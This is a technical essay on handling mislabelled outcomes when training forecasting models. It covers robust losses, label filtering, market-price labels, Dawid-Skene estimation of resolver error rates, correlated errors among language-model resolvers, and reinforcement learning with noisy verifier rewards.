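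*Symmetric Reinforcement Learning Loss for Robust Learning on Diverse Tasks* (2024) adapted symmetric cross-entropy to reinforcement learning to protect against noisy advantages. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (Hu and Ma, 2026) gave a general method for building symmetric losses. With two labels, a model trained on any exactly symmetric loss built this way still learns only which outcome is likelier, not how likely it is.

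### Treating surprising labels as suspect

Another group of methods keeps the loss and removes labels that are likely to be wrong. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so a high loss early in training suggests a wrong label. Small-loss selection therefore trains only on the examples with the lowest losses. Co-teaching does this with two networks, each of which trains on the examples that have the lowest losses under the other. Zhang and Sabuncu built a similar filter into a truncated version of their loss, which ignores any label that the model gives a probability of 0.5 or less. That threshold is sensible for distinguishing ten kinds of object, but on yes/no questions it discards every outcome that the model predicted was unlikely.

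Confident learning sets the threshold from the data. It takes forecasts from a model that hasn't trained on the questions being checked, and averages the Yes probabilities over all questions labelled Yes. A question labelled No is suspect if its Yes probability is above that average, and the same rule applies in reverse. Suppose half the questions in a dataset have a 90% chance of resolving Yes and half have a 10% chance, the forecasts match those chances exactly, and every label is correct. The average is then 82%, so every No among the 90% questions is suspect, and so is every Yes among the 10% questions. The method therefore flags a tenth of the correct labels as errors.

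Real datasets contain errors, so whether to discard surprising labels depends on how many of them are wrong. If a calibrated model forecasts 90% and the resolver mislabels 5% of outcomes in each direction, the probability that the event happened but was recorded as No is $0.9\times0.05=0.045$, and the probability that it didn't happen and was correctly recorded as No is $0.1\times0.95=0.095$. A No therefore appears 14% of the time, and only 32% of these labels are errors, so discarding them would mostly remove correct labels for unlikely outcomes.

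| Calibrated forecast | Labelled No | Share of these that are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32% | 11% |
| 90% | 14% | 32% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 5.9% | 84% |

If both outcomes are mislabelled at the same rate, a surprising label is more likely to be a mistake than a real upset only when the chance of an upset is smaller than the error rate. For the answerable questions in Bosse and colleagues' audit, the interval for the error rate was 0.6% to 7.2%, so the probability of the expected outcome must exceed a cutoff somewhere between 93% and 99.4% before a label that contradicts it is more likely wrong than right.

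Discarding the surprising labels also increases log loss on 90% events far more than it reduces it on 99% events. If a team leaves the errors in, the model learns to predict 86% for a 90% event, which adds 0.007 to its expected log loss. If the team discards every No, the model's prediction moves to its upper limit, say 99.9%, and the added loss is 0.37. For a 99% event, discarding every No reduces the added loss from 0.033 to 0.014.

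These figures assume a calibrated model, but models are often overconfident early in training. When a model assigns 99% to events whose true probability is 80%, only 17% of the No labels are errors. Filtering them out would remove the evidence that the model was overconfident.

Surprise is better used to decide which labels to check. Among 100 events with a 90% chance, a team would check the 14 or so labelled No and correct the mistakes it found. At 13 minutes each, this would take about three hours. The share of Yes labels would rise from 86% to 90.5%, which is slightly too high because the team wouldn't check the few non-events that the resolver had recorded as Yes. The checker shouldn't see the forecast, since a confident one could influence the verdict.

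*LWCal* (2026) gives surprising labels less weight instead of discarding them, and it improved calibration on tabular data with moderate noise. To bring the forecast back to its correct value, a No label would need a weight of about 0.68 in the 90% example and about 0.16 in the 99% example. Calculating these weights, too, requires knowing the error rate.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train models on mathematics and replace a label with the model's own majority answer once that answer is stable and gaining support. In forecasting, the majority answer for an event with a 70% chance would normally be Yes, so this method would change correct No labels to Yes.

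### Soft labels and label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces every 1 with a number such as 0.95 and every 0 with 0.05. People often use it to reduce overconfidence, but it shifts the optimal forecast exactly as 5% resolver errors would. If the labels already contain 5% errors and are then smoothed, the optimal forecast for an event with a 90% chance falls to 82.4%. The stretched labels of the previous section, 1.056 and −0.056, shift the forecast in the opposite direction. In the image experiments of Wang and colleagues, with 40% of the labels changed, accuracy was 78.4% with smoothing and 78.7% without it.

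Soft labels are more promising if they carry information about the particular question. A resolver could report an 80% probability that the event occurred, and the training score would be 0.8 times the score for Yes plus 0.2 times the score for No. If events like this one occurred 80% of the time, and the resolver's probabilities are equally reliable for every kind of question, the average soft label equals $q$.

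However, any miscalibration in the resolver carries over to the forecasts. Suppose an underconfident resolver gives 90% when the correct probability is 99%, and 10% when it is 1%. For events with a 2% chance of happening, its soft labels would average nearly 11%, while its Yes and No answers would average 1%. Several resolvers together can provide a better-founded probability than one resolver's stated confidence. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses corrected labels of this kind to recalibrate a model.

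### Market prices as labels

A prediction market's price is a soft label that needs no resolver. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three possible labels: the price on the forecast date, a later price, and the outcome. The forecast-date price is better when the training data contain few similar questions, because a single outcome carries little information. With many similar questions, the randomness in outcomes averages out but the market's errors remain. Training only on prices would also make it hard for a model to beat the market.

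Mixing the two reduces both problems. If the label is half price and half outcome, a market that is 10 points too high shifts the optimum by only 5. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier system that accepted any forecast between the price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. With a price of 60% and an outcome of Yes, it accepted 60% to 75%. A forecast equal to the price passed whatever the outcome, so this rule favoured agreement with the market.

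A late price has some of the advantages of the other two. Suppose an event has a 70% chance today, and news next month will move the price to 90% with probability two thirds and to 30% otherwise. The late price averages 70%, as the outcome does, but its variance is 0.08 compared with 0.21 for the outcome, so training on outcomes would take about 2.6 times as many questions to reach the same precision.

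Like the prices in Levy's experiments, a late price includes any resolution errors that traders expect. It also includes the traders' mistakes. If contracts on events with a 2% chance usually sell for 4 cents, the model learns to predict 4%. Prices in markets with few participants are even noisier, so Lee and colleagues suggest giving them less weight.

Lee and colleagues also propose using late prices as labels for questions that haven't resolved, especially when the price is close to 0 or 1. Selecting for such prices can introduce a severe bias. Suppose there are 100 questions about whether something will happen by December, each with a 30% chance. By June it has happened in 15 cases, and those contracts trade near 1, while the other 85 trade at about 0.18. The average of all 100 prices is 0.30, which matches the original probability. But keeping only the near-certain prices leaves 15 questions,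 all labelled Yes. A dataset of every question that had resolved by June would have the same bias. The remedy is to use all the late prices, or to include only questions whose deadline has passed.

### Dropping uncertain questions

The *Future-as-Label* pipeline discards questions that the resolver is unsure about. This is harmless only if the resolver is equally likely to be sure when the event happened and when it didn't. If $c_1$ and $c_0$ are the shares of events and non-events that survive the filter, and the surviving labels are correct, filtering multiplies the odds of Yes by $c_1/c_0$.

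Suppose the resolver finds clear reports of 90% of the events that happened, but confidently resolves only 60% of the non-events, because an empty search gives it low confidence. Of 100 questions, each with a 30% chance of Yes, the dataset keeps 27 Yes labels and 42 No labels, so the model learns to predict 39%. If the resolver instead treats an empty search as a confident No and has low confidence about thinly reported events, the dataset might keep 70% of the events and 95% of the non-events, and the model learns to predict 24%. Every remaining label is correct in both cases, so an audit of the finished dataset would find no errors, and correcting for $e_0$ and $e_1$ would change nothing.

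The bias is smallest for prominent events, since the resolver gives high-confidence answers for nearly all of them. It is larger for obscure events, which also leave fewer training examples after filtering. A test set from the same pipeline would have the same gaps. Turtel and colleagues acknowledge that automated resolution may introduce "biases or coverage gaps". They suggest that their model's gains may have carried over to Metaculus partly because Metaculus questions often concern events with more press coverage.

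Filters are much safer when they use only information from before the forecast date. Before anyone knew the answers, Bosse and colleagues rejected most of their candidate questions for reasons such as unclear wording. Such a filter changes which questions the model sees but not the correct probability for each one. Once the outcome is known, a team should remove only questions that have no answer, and either give doubtful ones a soft label or check them by hand.

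### Resolving again after a delay

Some errors disappear as late reports arrive and people correct mistakes. If waiting three months reduced $e_1$ from 15% to 5%, with $e_0$ still at 1%, the learned forecast for a 60% event would improve from 51% to 57%. No published work seems to measure how much a delay improves a forecasting dataset.

Waiting also creates errors. A resolver that looks in September may find that a minister has left office and record Yes, although the question asked about June and she left in July. Official statistics are revised, so a resolver may record the latest unemployment rate when the question asked for the first published one. Web pages about obscure events may disappear or change, while major events remain easy to verify, so checking again later helps most on questions whose first resolution was already reliable.

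A team that re-resolves only the surprising labels will correct errors in one direction and leave the rest. Re-resolving a random sample avoids this, and the share of labels that change roughly indicates whether to re-resolve the whole dataset.

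## Estimating how reliable each resolver is

Comparing several resolvers' answers to the same question can reveal their error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. An unlikely outcome doesn't make resolvers disagree, because they are all judging the same outcome, but a mistake does unless they all make it. Language-model resolvers, however, share mistakes far more often than the standard method assumes.

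### The Dawid-Skene model

The method comes from medicine, where patient records contain mistakes and the correct entry is often unavailable. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from the observers' answers alone. For forecasting questions, the model assumes that every question has a hidden outcome $y$, that a share $\pi$ of the events happen, and that each resolver has its own error table, which for yes-or-no questions contains only $e_0$ and $e_1$. It also assumes that resolvers make mistakes independently, given the outcome. Liu and Chen's method of estimating error rates from agreement relies on the same independence, but it gives every reporter the same rates.

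At least three resolvers are necessary. Two resolvers can produce four pairs of answers, whose frequencies give three independent numbers, but the model has five unknowns ($\pi$ and two error rates per resolver). Three resolvers give seven numbers for seven unknowns. The model can then usually fit the answers perfectly even if the resolvers' mistakes aren't independent, so testing independence requires a fourth resolver or some checked answers.

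If the outcomes were known, the error rates would follow by counting, and if the error rates were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each outcome. The algorithm alternates between the two. Let $\mu_i$ be the current probability that event $i$ happened, and $z_{ij}$ the answer of resolver $j$. The first step estimates the error rates:

$$e_{1j}=\frac{\sum_i \mu_i(1-z_{ij})}{\sum_i \mu_i},\qquad e_{0j}=\frac{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)z_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)}.$$

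The second step updates the outcomes:

$$\mu_i=\frac{\pi a_i}{\pi a_i+(1-\pi)b_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the probability of the resolvers' answers if the event happened, and $b_i$ is their probability if it didn't. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, start the process by setting $\mu_i$ to the share of resolvers that answered Yes.

### One round on ten questions

Suppose resolvers A, B and C all answer the same ten questions:

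| A | B | C | Number of questions | Starting probability of Yes | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2 | 100% | 99% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 67% | 93% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 1 | 67% | 84% |
| No | No | Yes | 2 | 33% | 12% |
| No | No | No | 4 | 0% | 1% |

The starting probabilities add up to 4 events out of 10, so $\pi$ is 40%. Resolver A answered No to one question with a probability of 67% and two with a probability of 33%. It therefore missed an expected 1.33 of the 4 events, which makes its $e_1$ one third. Similar sums give the other rates:

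| Resolver | $e_0$ | $e_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/18 (6%) | 1/3 (33%) |
| B | 1/9 (11%) | 1/6 (17%) |
| C | 5/18 (28%) | 1/6 (17%) |

On the question where A answered No and the others answered Yes, the probability of these answers is 1/3 × 5/6 × 5/6 = 0.231 if the event happened and 17/18 × 1/9 × 5/18 = 0.029 if it didn't. Weighted by 40% and 60%, these become 0.0926 and 0.0175, so the new probability of Yes is 84%.

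Both questions with two Yes votes and one No started at 67%. They now differ because A rarely gives a false Yes, while C often does.

Further rounds exaggerate these differences. In this example, they end up estimating that B never makes mistakes, because the other two never outvoted B, but ten questions are too few to establish that. The procedure can also settle on a poor solution, since it only guarantees a local optimum. One such solution reverses every answer and treats all the resolvers as usually wrong, so it is sensible to start near the majority vote.

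The gain over majority voting comes from giving more weight to more accurate resolvers. At a 50% base rate, if one resolver with 95% accuracy answers Yes and three with 70% accuracy each answer No, the probability of Yes is 60%. Raykar and colleagues tested this weighting on 2,115 mammogram findings with known biopsy results, using five simulated radiologists, two good and three poor. The AUC of the estimated answers was 0.991, against 0.962 for majority voting. But the simulation made the radiologists' errors independent. With four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the AUC was 0.944, against 0.937 for majority voting.

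### Difficult questions and joint training

Giving each resolver a single error table treats a famous election and an obscure tender notice as equally easy to resolve. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) surveys extensions that add a difficulty for each question. One of these, GLAD (2009), sets the probability of a correct answer to $1/(1+e^{-s_j t_i})$, where $s_j$ is the resolver's skill and $t_i$ is how easy the question is. A resolver with 95% accuracy on an ordinary question would have 64% accuracy on one whose $t_i$ is a fifth as large.

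Difficulty accounts for some shared mistakes. If every resolver has a 1% error rate on half of the questions and 9% on the rest, two resolvers are both wrong on 0.41% of questions, compared with 0.25% if the rate were 5% throughout. But GLAD assumes that a resolver with any positive skill has at least a 50% chance of being right on every question. So if a question misleads nearly every resolver, GLAD will treat it as easy and the wrong answer as the truth.

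Raykar and colleagues also trained a predictor and the error tables together. Their method replaces the overall base rate $\pi$ with the predictor's probability for each case. In one mammogram test, the estimated answers had an AUC of 0.972 with this method, versus 0.921 when the answers were estimated first and the predictor was trained afterwards.

Using this method for forecasting would be risky because the forecast would influence its own label. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a resolver that is wrong 5% of the time in each direction records No. The probability that the event happened is then 17%. With an overconfident forecast of 99%, the method calculates 84% instead, so the training label would mostly confirm the forecast instead of correcting it. More resolvers reduce this problem, provided they are independent.

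*Deep Learning from Crowds* (Rodrigues and Pereira, 2017) uses a crowd layer to train the predictor and the error tables together in one neural network. The network first produces a shared prediction, and a separate set of weights for each rater then converts it into that rater's expected answer. After training, the user removes these weights and keeps the shared prediction. This method resembles forward correction with learned error rates. On photographs that online workers had labelled with 69% accuracy, the network reached 83.2% accuracy. Training on Dawid-Skene labels gave 80.8%, training on majority votes gave 76.7%, and training on correct labels gave 90.0%.

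Rodrigues and Pereira warn that if the layer has too many weights, the shared prediction may no longer represent the truth. Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu (*Deep Learning From Crowdsourced Labels*, 2023) later proved that this kind of training can recover the error tables and the correct predictor, even when each rater labels only some of the items.

Researchers now apply the 1979 model to language-model judges, models that grade other models' answers. *AGORA* (2026) covers its use on small evaluation sets, with examples of 50 items. Error rates are hard to estimate from so few items. With a 30% base rate, only 15 of the 50 would be Yes, and a judge with an $e_1$ of 5% would get less than one of those wrong on average. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the 1979 model's remaining uncertainty about each answer to rank judgements by how likely they are to be wrong.

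### When two votes are really one

Suppose 30% of events happen and three resolvers each have 95% accuracy. Two answer Yes and one answers No. If their errors are independent, the probability of Yes is

$$\frac{0.3\times0.95^2\times0.05}{0.3\times0.95^2\times0.05+0.7\times0.05^2\times0.95}\approx 89\%.$$

If the two Yes votes come from identical copies, they count as one vote. One Yes and one No from equally accurate resolvers cancel out, which leaves the base rate of 30%.

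If three independent resolvers each have an error rate of 5%, majority voting would be wrong on 0.7% of questions. If two of the three are copies of each other, it would be wrong on 5%, the same as a single resolver. The Dawid-Skene model is even worse at judging which resolvers are reliable. Because the copies always agree, the model's best fit assumes that they never make mistakes and that the third resolver is wrong in every disagreement. It would estimate the third resolver's $e_0$ at 7% and its $e_1$ at 15%, although both are actually 5%.

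### How often language-model resolvers share mistakes

Bosse and colleagues' three Gemini 3 Pro agents are close to this case. Two shared a prompt, and the third had a different one. The three split on 131 of the 1,499 questions (8.7%). The two with the same prompt disagreed on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on 100 to 102. The different prompt may have made the third agent more independent, or it may only have caused more mistakes.

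If all three agents made independent errors at the same rate, 131 splits would imply that each was wrong about 3% of the time. The expected number of questions that all three got wrong would then be 0.04, so there would almost certainly be none. But Bosse and colleagues describe a question that the Gemini agents all got wrong, on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The agents found nothing in their searches and took that as a No.

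The tiebreaker's record also suggests that the models' errors are not independent. When two Gemini agents outvoted the third, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with the majority 74% of the time. If each agent erred independently 3% of the time, the majority would be right in 97% of splits, and an equally accurate tiebreaker would agree with it 94% of the time. Either the split questions were hard for every model, or the two agents in the majority often made the same mistake.

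*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested combinations of three models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market. The models were GPT-5 Nano (which the results tables call GPT-4o), DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. For each question, all three received the same set of up to ten documents, published no later than a day after the resolution date.

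| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 81.2% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Debate, then vote | 76.1% |

The three models' errors had correlations of 0.53 to 0.69, and the models gained almost nothing from majority voting. Three models with 82% accuracy and independent errors would reach about 91% by majority vote. The models all agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on about 114 of them, compared with about seven if their errors had been independent. These shared errors made up more than half of the majority vote's roughly 203 mistakes.

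A split vote is still a useful warning that the majority answer may be wrong. The majority was right on 57.8% of the 211 split questions, compared with 88.3% of the unanimous ones. When the models agreed, their stated confidence helped identify which answers were more reliable. Unanimous answers were right 97.9% of the time when average confidence was above the median, and 75.4% of the time otherwise.

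Some of the correlation comes from the shared documents. For example, every model answered No when asked whether the S&P 500 stock index would exceed 6,699.99 before 2026. It did, but all ten documents were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. Separate searches might avoid some of these mistakes, but the Gemini agents' separate searches on the sanctions question all found nothing.

Only 88 of the 3,567 individual answers changed during the debates, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. A net loss of two answers can't explain a gap of seven percentage points, so the answers must already have been worse before the debates began. These counts don't really support Kota's claim that the debates did poorly because confident models persuaded others to abandon correct answers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effects of debate itself.

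These accuracy figures measure agreement with Kalshi's resolutions. If Kalshi's staff recorded an outcome wrongly, a model that got it right would be marked wrong.

### Do different companies' models help?

A common way to summarise correlated errors is the effective number of judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as that of the actual panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five open-weight models, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. They caution that this number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

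More accurate models shared even more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Although they come from three different companies, they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models increased the effective number of judges, but not necessarily accuracy. A mixed panel of eleven models had an effective number of 3.8 and was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote. The three strong models had an effective number of 1.4 and were right 93.3% of the time.

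Hossain and colleagues also found that, on their main dataset, judges' errors were as correlated on average when the judges had different types of prompt as when they had the same type. So the extra disagreement from the third prompt in Bosse and colleagues' resolver doesn't show that varying prompts reliably produces independent answers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran the Dawid-Skene model on nine judges from seven model families that decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The panel had an effective size of 2.2, meaning it was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time and Dawid-Skene 70.7%, so estimating the error tables slightly reduced accuracy. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

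Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings, because many of the sentences are ambiguous and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose. But the effective size was also about 2.0 on a second task with more clear-cut answers. On a two-answer version of the sentence task, Dawid-Skene did help a little, raising accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%.

### Language models on disputed markets

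Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five language models to resolve 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed through UMA and later settled. The models used only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times per market, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreement with UMA | Same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
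| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The first column measures agreement with UMA's resolution, not with what happened. Wen and colleagues describe one dispute over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025. He wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit, and the vote went to No. A model that answered No would agree with UMA, but that wouldn't settle whether the outfit was a suit.

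The study may not measure agreement with voters, because Wen and colleagues included markets with a single dispute. A first dispute normally just resets the question, so some of these markets probably settled without a vote. The study also doesn't report how often the answer was No, so a program that always answered No might have scored well.

A model can also give the same answer three times and be wrong. GPT-4o Search Preview was more consistent than GPT-4o but agreed with UMA less often. Repeated runs of one model are much like the identical copies in the earlier example, and they mainly reduce random variation.

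The study also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules alone. On a balanced set of 1,098 markets, the best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A team therefore can't rely on a model reading the rules to pick out the questions that need extra resolvers.

### Voters paid to agree

A vote among hundreds of UMA token holders may not provide far more independent evidence than three language models, because UMA takes tokens from voters who give an "incorrect" answer and judges correctness only by the result of the vote. A voter who thinks the evidence favours Yes, but expects most tokens to go to No, does better by voting No.

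This works well when the facts are clear, because each voter expects the others to follow them. When the wording is unclear, voters have to guess which reading the others will choose, and they may all rely on the same public discussion, market price or statement from a prominent holder. UMA keeps votes secret until voting ends, which stops voters from copying each other's votes but not from forming the same expectation.

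The 565 participants in the Iran vote therefore didn't provide 565 separate readings of the agreement. The Dawid-Skene model, applied to such votes, would estimate low error rates for voters who predicted the majority well, whether or not they had read the contract carefully.

### Mistakes that every resolver makes

When only some resolvers make correlated errors, their disagreements with the others give evidence of those errors, but a bias that all resolvers share produces no such evidence. Suppose 300 of 1,000 events happen, but 45 of them never appear in the news, and every resolver treats an empty search as a No. Each resolver also makes independent errors 2% of the time in each direction. The Dawid-Skene model would estimate that about 255 events happened and that every resolver's $e_1$ is 2%, when the true $e_1$ is about 16%.

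The answers would look the same if only 255 events had happened. No calculation based on the answers alone can tell the two cases apart, and adding more resolvers with the same habit would only increase the model's certainty. If a team used the 2% rates in a correction formula and 15% of the events that happen went unreported, a forecaster would learn to predict 51% for events with a 60% chance.

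Questions that need annulment have the same problem. The model can include "annulled" as a third answer, but this doesn't help if all the resolvers fail to annul such questions, as Bosse and colleagues' Gemini agents did.

Finding mistakes that resolvers share requires evidence from outside those resolvers. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted answers, which can show how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. This set has to include questions on which the resolvers agreed. In Bosse and colleagues' dataset, checking all 131 split questions at 13 minutes each would take about 28 hours and wouldn't reveal any mistake on which the three agents agreed. Checking a random 100 of the unanimous questions would take about 22 hours. The checker would also need to use sources the agents didn't, such as the official sanctions list, because repeating the same searches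 could lead to the same wrong answer.

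## What reinforcement learning does with wrong rewards

Hand checks are slow and resolvers share mistakes, so some wrong labels will reach training. Researchers disagree about how much harm they do. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and coding, where RLVR gives a fixed reward to each answer that a checker accepts. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed the rewards on up to 20% of coding problems, and their model scored less than one percentage point lower. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model on only wrong answers to maths problems, and it scored 8 to 10 points lower. The kind of error differs between the two experiments, and this matters more than the difference in the amount.

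### Learning from random rewards

The dispute began with *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025), which trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. These figures come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors.

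Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the gain must have another source. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse when trained the same way, and most of the gain disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 competition. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Another explanation is that clipping, which limits how far one update can move the model, may amplify a style of reasoning the model already tends to use. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to explain the gain, and point to gains in some strong models outside the Qwen family. Gupta and Joshi regard the question as open.

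In a second study from 2025, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. It learned nothing when 50% of questions had reversed rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, so the literature may overstate how well RLVR tolerates wrong rewards.

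### Random errors and Youden's J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain why a model can learn from a checker that often makes mistakes. Here $e_0$ is the probability that the checker rewards a wrong answer (a false positive) and $e_1$ the probability that it rejects a correct one (a false negative). Their theory depends on the same factor as *Noise-corrected GRPO*,

$$J = 1-e_0-e_1,$$

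which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, a measure known as Youden's J. A perfect checker has a J of 1, a coin flip has a J of 0, and a checker that rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative J.

Suppose the model answers a problem wrongly with probability $b$. With the original GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation $s$ of the rewards, training changes $b$ at the rate

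$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,b^2(1-b)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. This version treats all correct answers as one option and all wrong answers as another. Everything on the right apart from $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction. If it is positive, wrong answers die out, and errors only affect how long this takes. If it is zero, the model drifts, and if it is negative, the wrong answers take over. The formula also shows that a model that never finds the correct answer ($b=1$) cannot start learning it.

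When 25% of right answers are scored as wrong and 25% of wrong answers are scored as right, $J$ is 0.5. The model then learns at half the normal speed on a problem it gets wrong half the time. On a problem it gets wrong 10% of the time, it learns at about a third of the normal speed, because the errors also increase $s$.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the checker's verdict on each rollout at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

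| False positives | False negatives | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts, and the theory also fits the two rows with $J=0.3$ fairly well. For a problem that the model gets wrong 87% of the time, the formula gives about half the normal speed with false negatives only and about a quarter with false positives only. The observed gains were 40% and 23% of the gain with a perfect checker. Rewarding 70% of wrong answers does more harm at this stage than rejecting 70% of correct ones, because the model produces so many wrong answers.

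The last row fits less well. A $J$ of −0.1 should cause a slow decline, but the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that as the model got worse, its answers grew too long, so the software cut them off and gave them no reward, which added false negatives.

### Errors on one rollout and errors on a whole question

Rad and colleagues flipped each rollout's reward separately, whereas a wrong entry in the answer key affects every rollout on that question. Even with a perfect answer key, a checker's mistakes tend to cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which a checker's failures on eight rollouts of the same question had a correlation of 0.53, although some of this may reflect how hard the question was.

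Plesner and colleagues compared the two kinds of error on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 problems and scored it on roughly the share of tests its programs passed. At an error rate of 10%, they flipped single test results, all the results for one rollout, or all the results for every rollout on a problem.

| What they flipped (10%) | Best score | Final score |
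|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Every rollout on a problem | 0.891 | 0.883 |
| One rollout | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| One test result | 0.854 | 0.852 |

Flipping all of a problem's rewards together did the least damage. It reverses the sign of every advantage without changing its size, so if it happens with probability $e$, the average update is $1-2e$ times the correct one. At 20%, the average update keeps its direction and 60% of its size. Flipping rewards separately can also create differences between rollouts that deserve the same reward. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct, flipping the whole group causes no update because the rewards stay equal. Separate 10% flips have a 57% chance of marking at least one of the eight wrong, which teaches the model to avoid a correct answer. However, the comparison uses only two runs for each of the last two rows.

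In a larger set of runs with whole-problem flips, the score stayed within one point of the baseline at error rates of 5% to 20%. It was 1.4 points below the baseline at 25%, 2.0 points below at 30%, and much lower at error rates of 40% and above. Each score is an average over a few runs on 90 test problems. At 20%, the 95% interval for the difference from the baseline runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

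This experiment is the closest match in the coding literature to a wrong resolution, but Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up. Over several passes, a problem with a 20% error rate gets the correct reward about four times out of five, so the correct signal outweighs the errors. A wrong answer key stays wrong on every pass. Correct answers to that question never earn a reward, so the true positive rate is 0 and $J$ cannot be positive. The model can then get the question right only through what it learns from other questions.

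### Wrong labels that the model never produces

Permanent errors can still be harmless if the model never gives the wrong answer in the key. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 17 but the key has 5,208. If none of the rollouts ends in 5,208, they all get zero reward, every advantage is zero, and the model doesn't change. Supervised training would push the model towards 5,208 because it trains on the label itself. RLVR avoids this because it is on-policy, meaning that it trains only on answers the model has just generated.

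Yang and colleagues call such a label inactive. If the answer key lists 19, a common wrong answer to this problem, some rollouts will match it and earn a reward. That label is active, and training on it makes the wrong answer more frequent.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems with each kind of wrong label. For inactive labels, they used strings the model was unlikely to output. For active labels, they took a wrong answer from the model's current rollouts, so the label always matched at least one of them. The scores are averages over six maths benchmarks, on which the untrained model scored 24.8%.

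| Share of wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, refined | Active | Active, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

When 90% of the labels were inactive, the model still gained more than 11 points from the 80 problems whose labels were correct. With 90% active labels, it performed worse than before training. But inactive labels do waste the rollouts generated for them.

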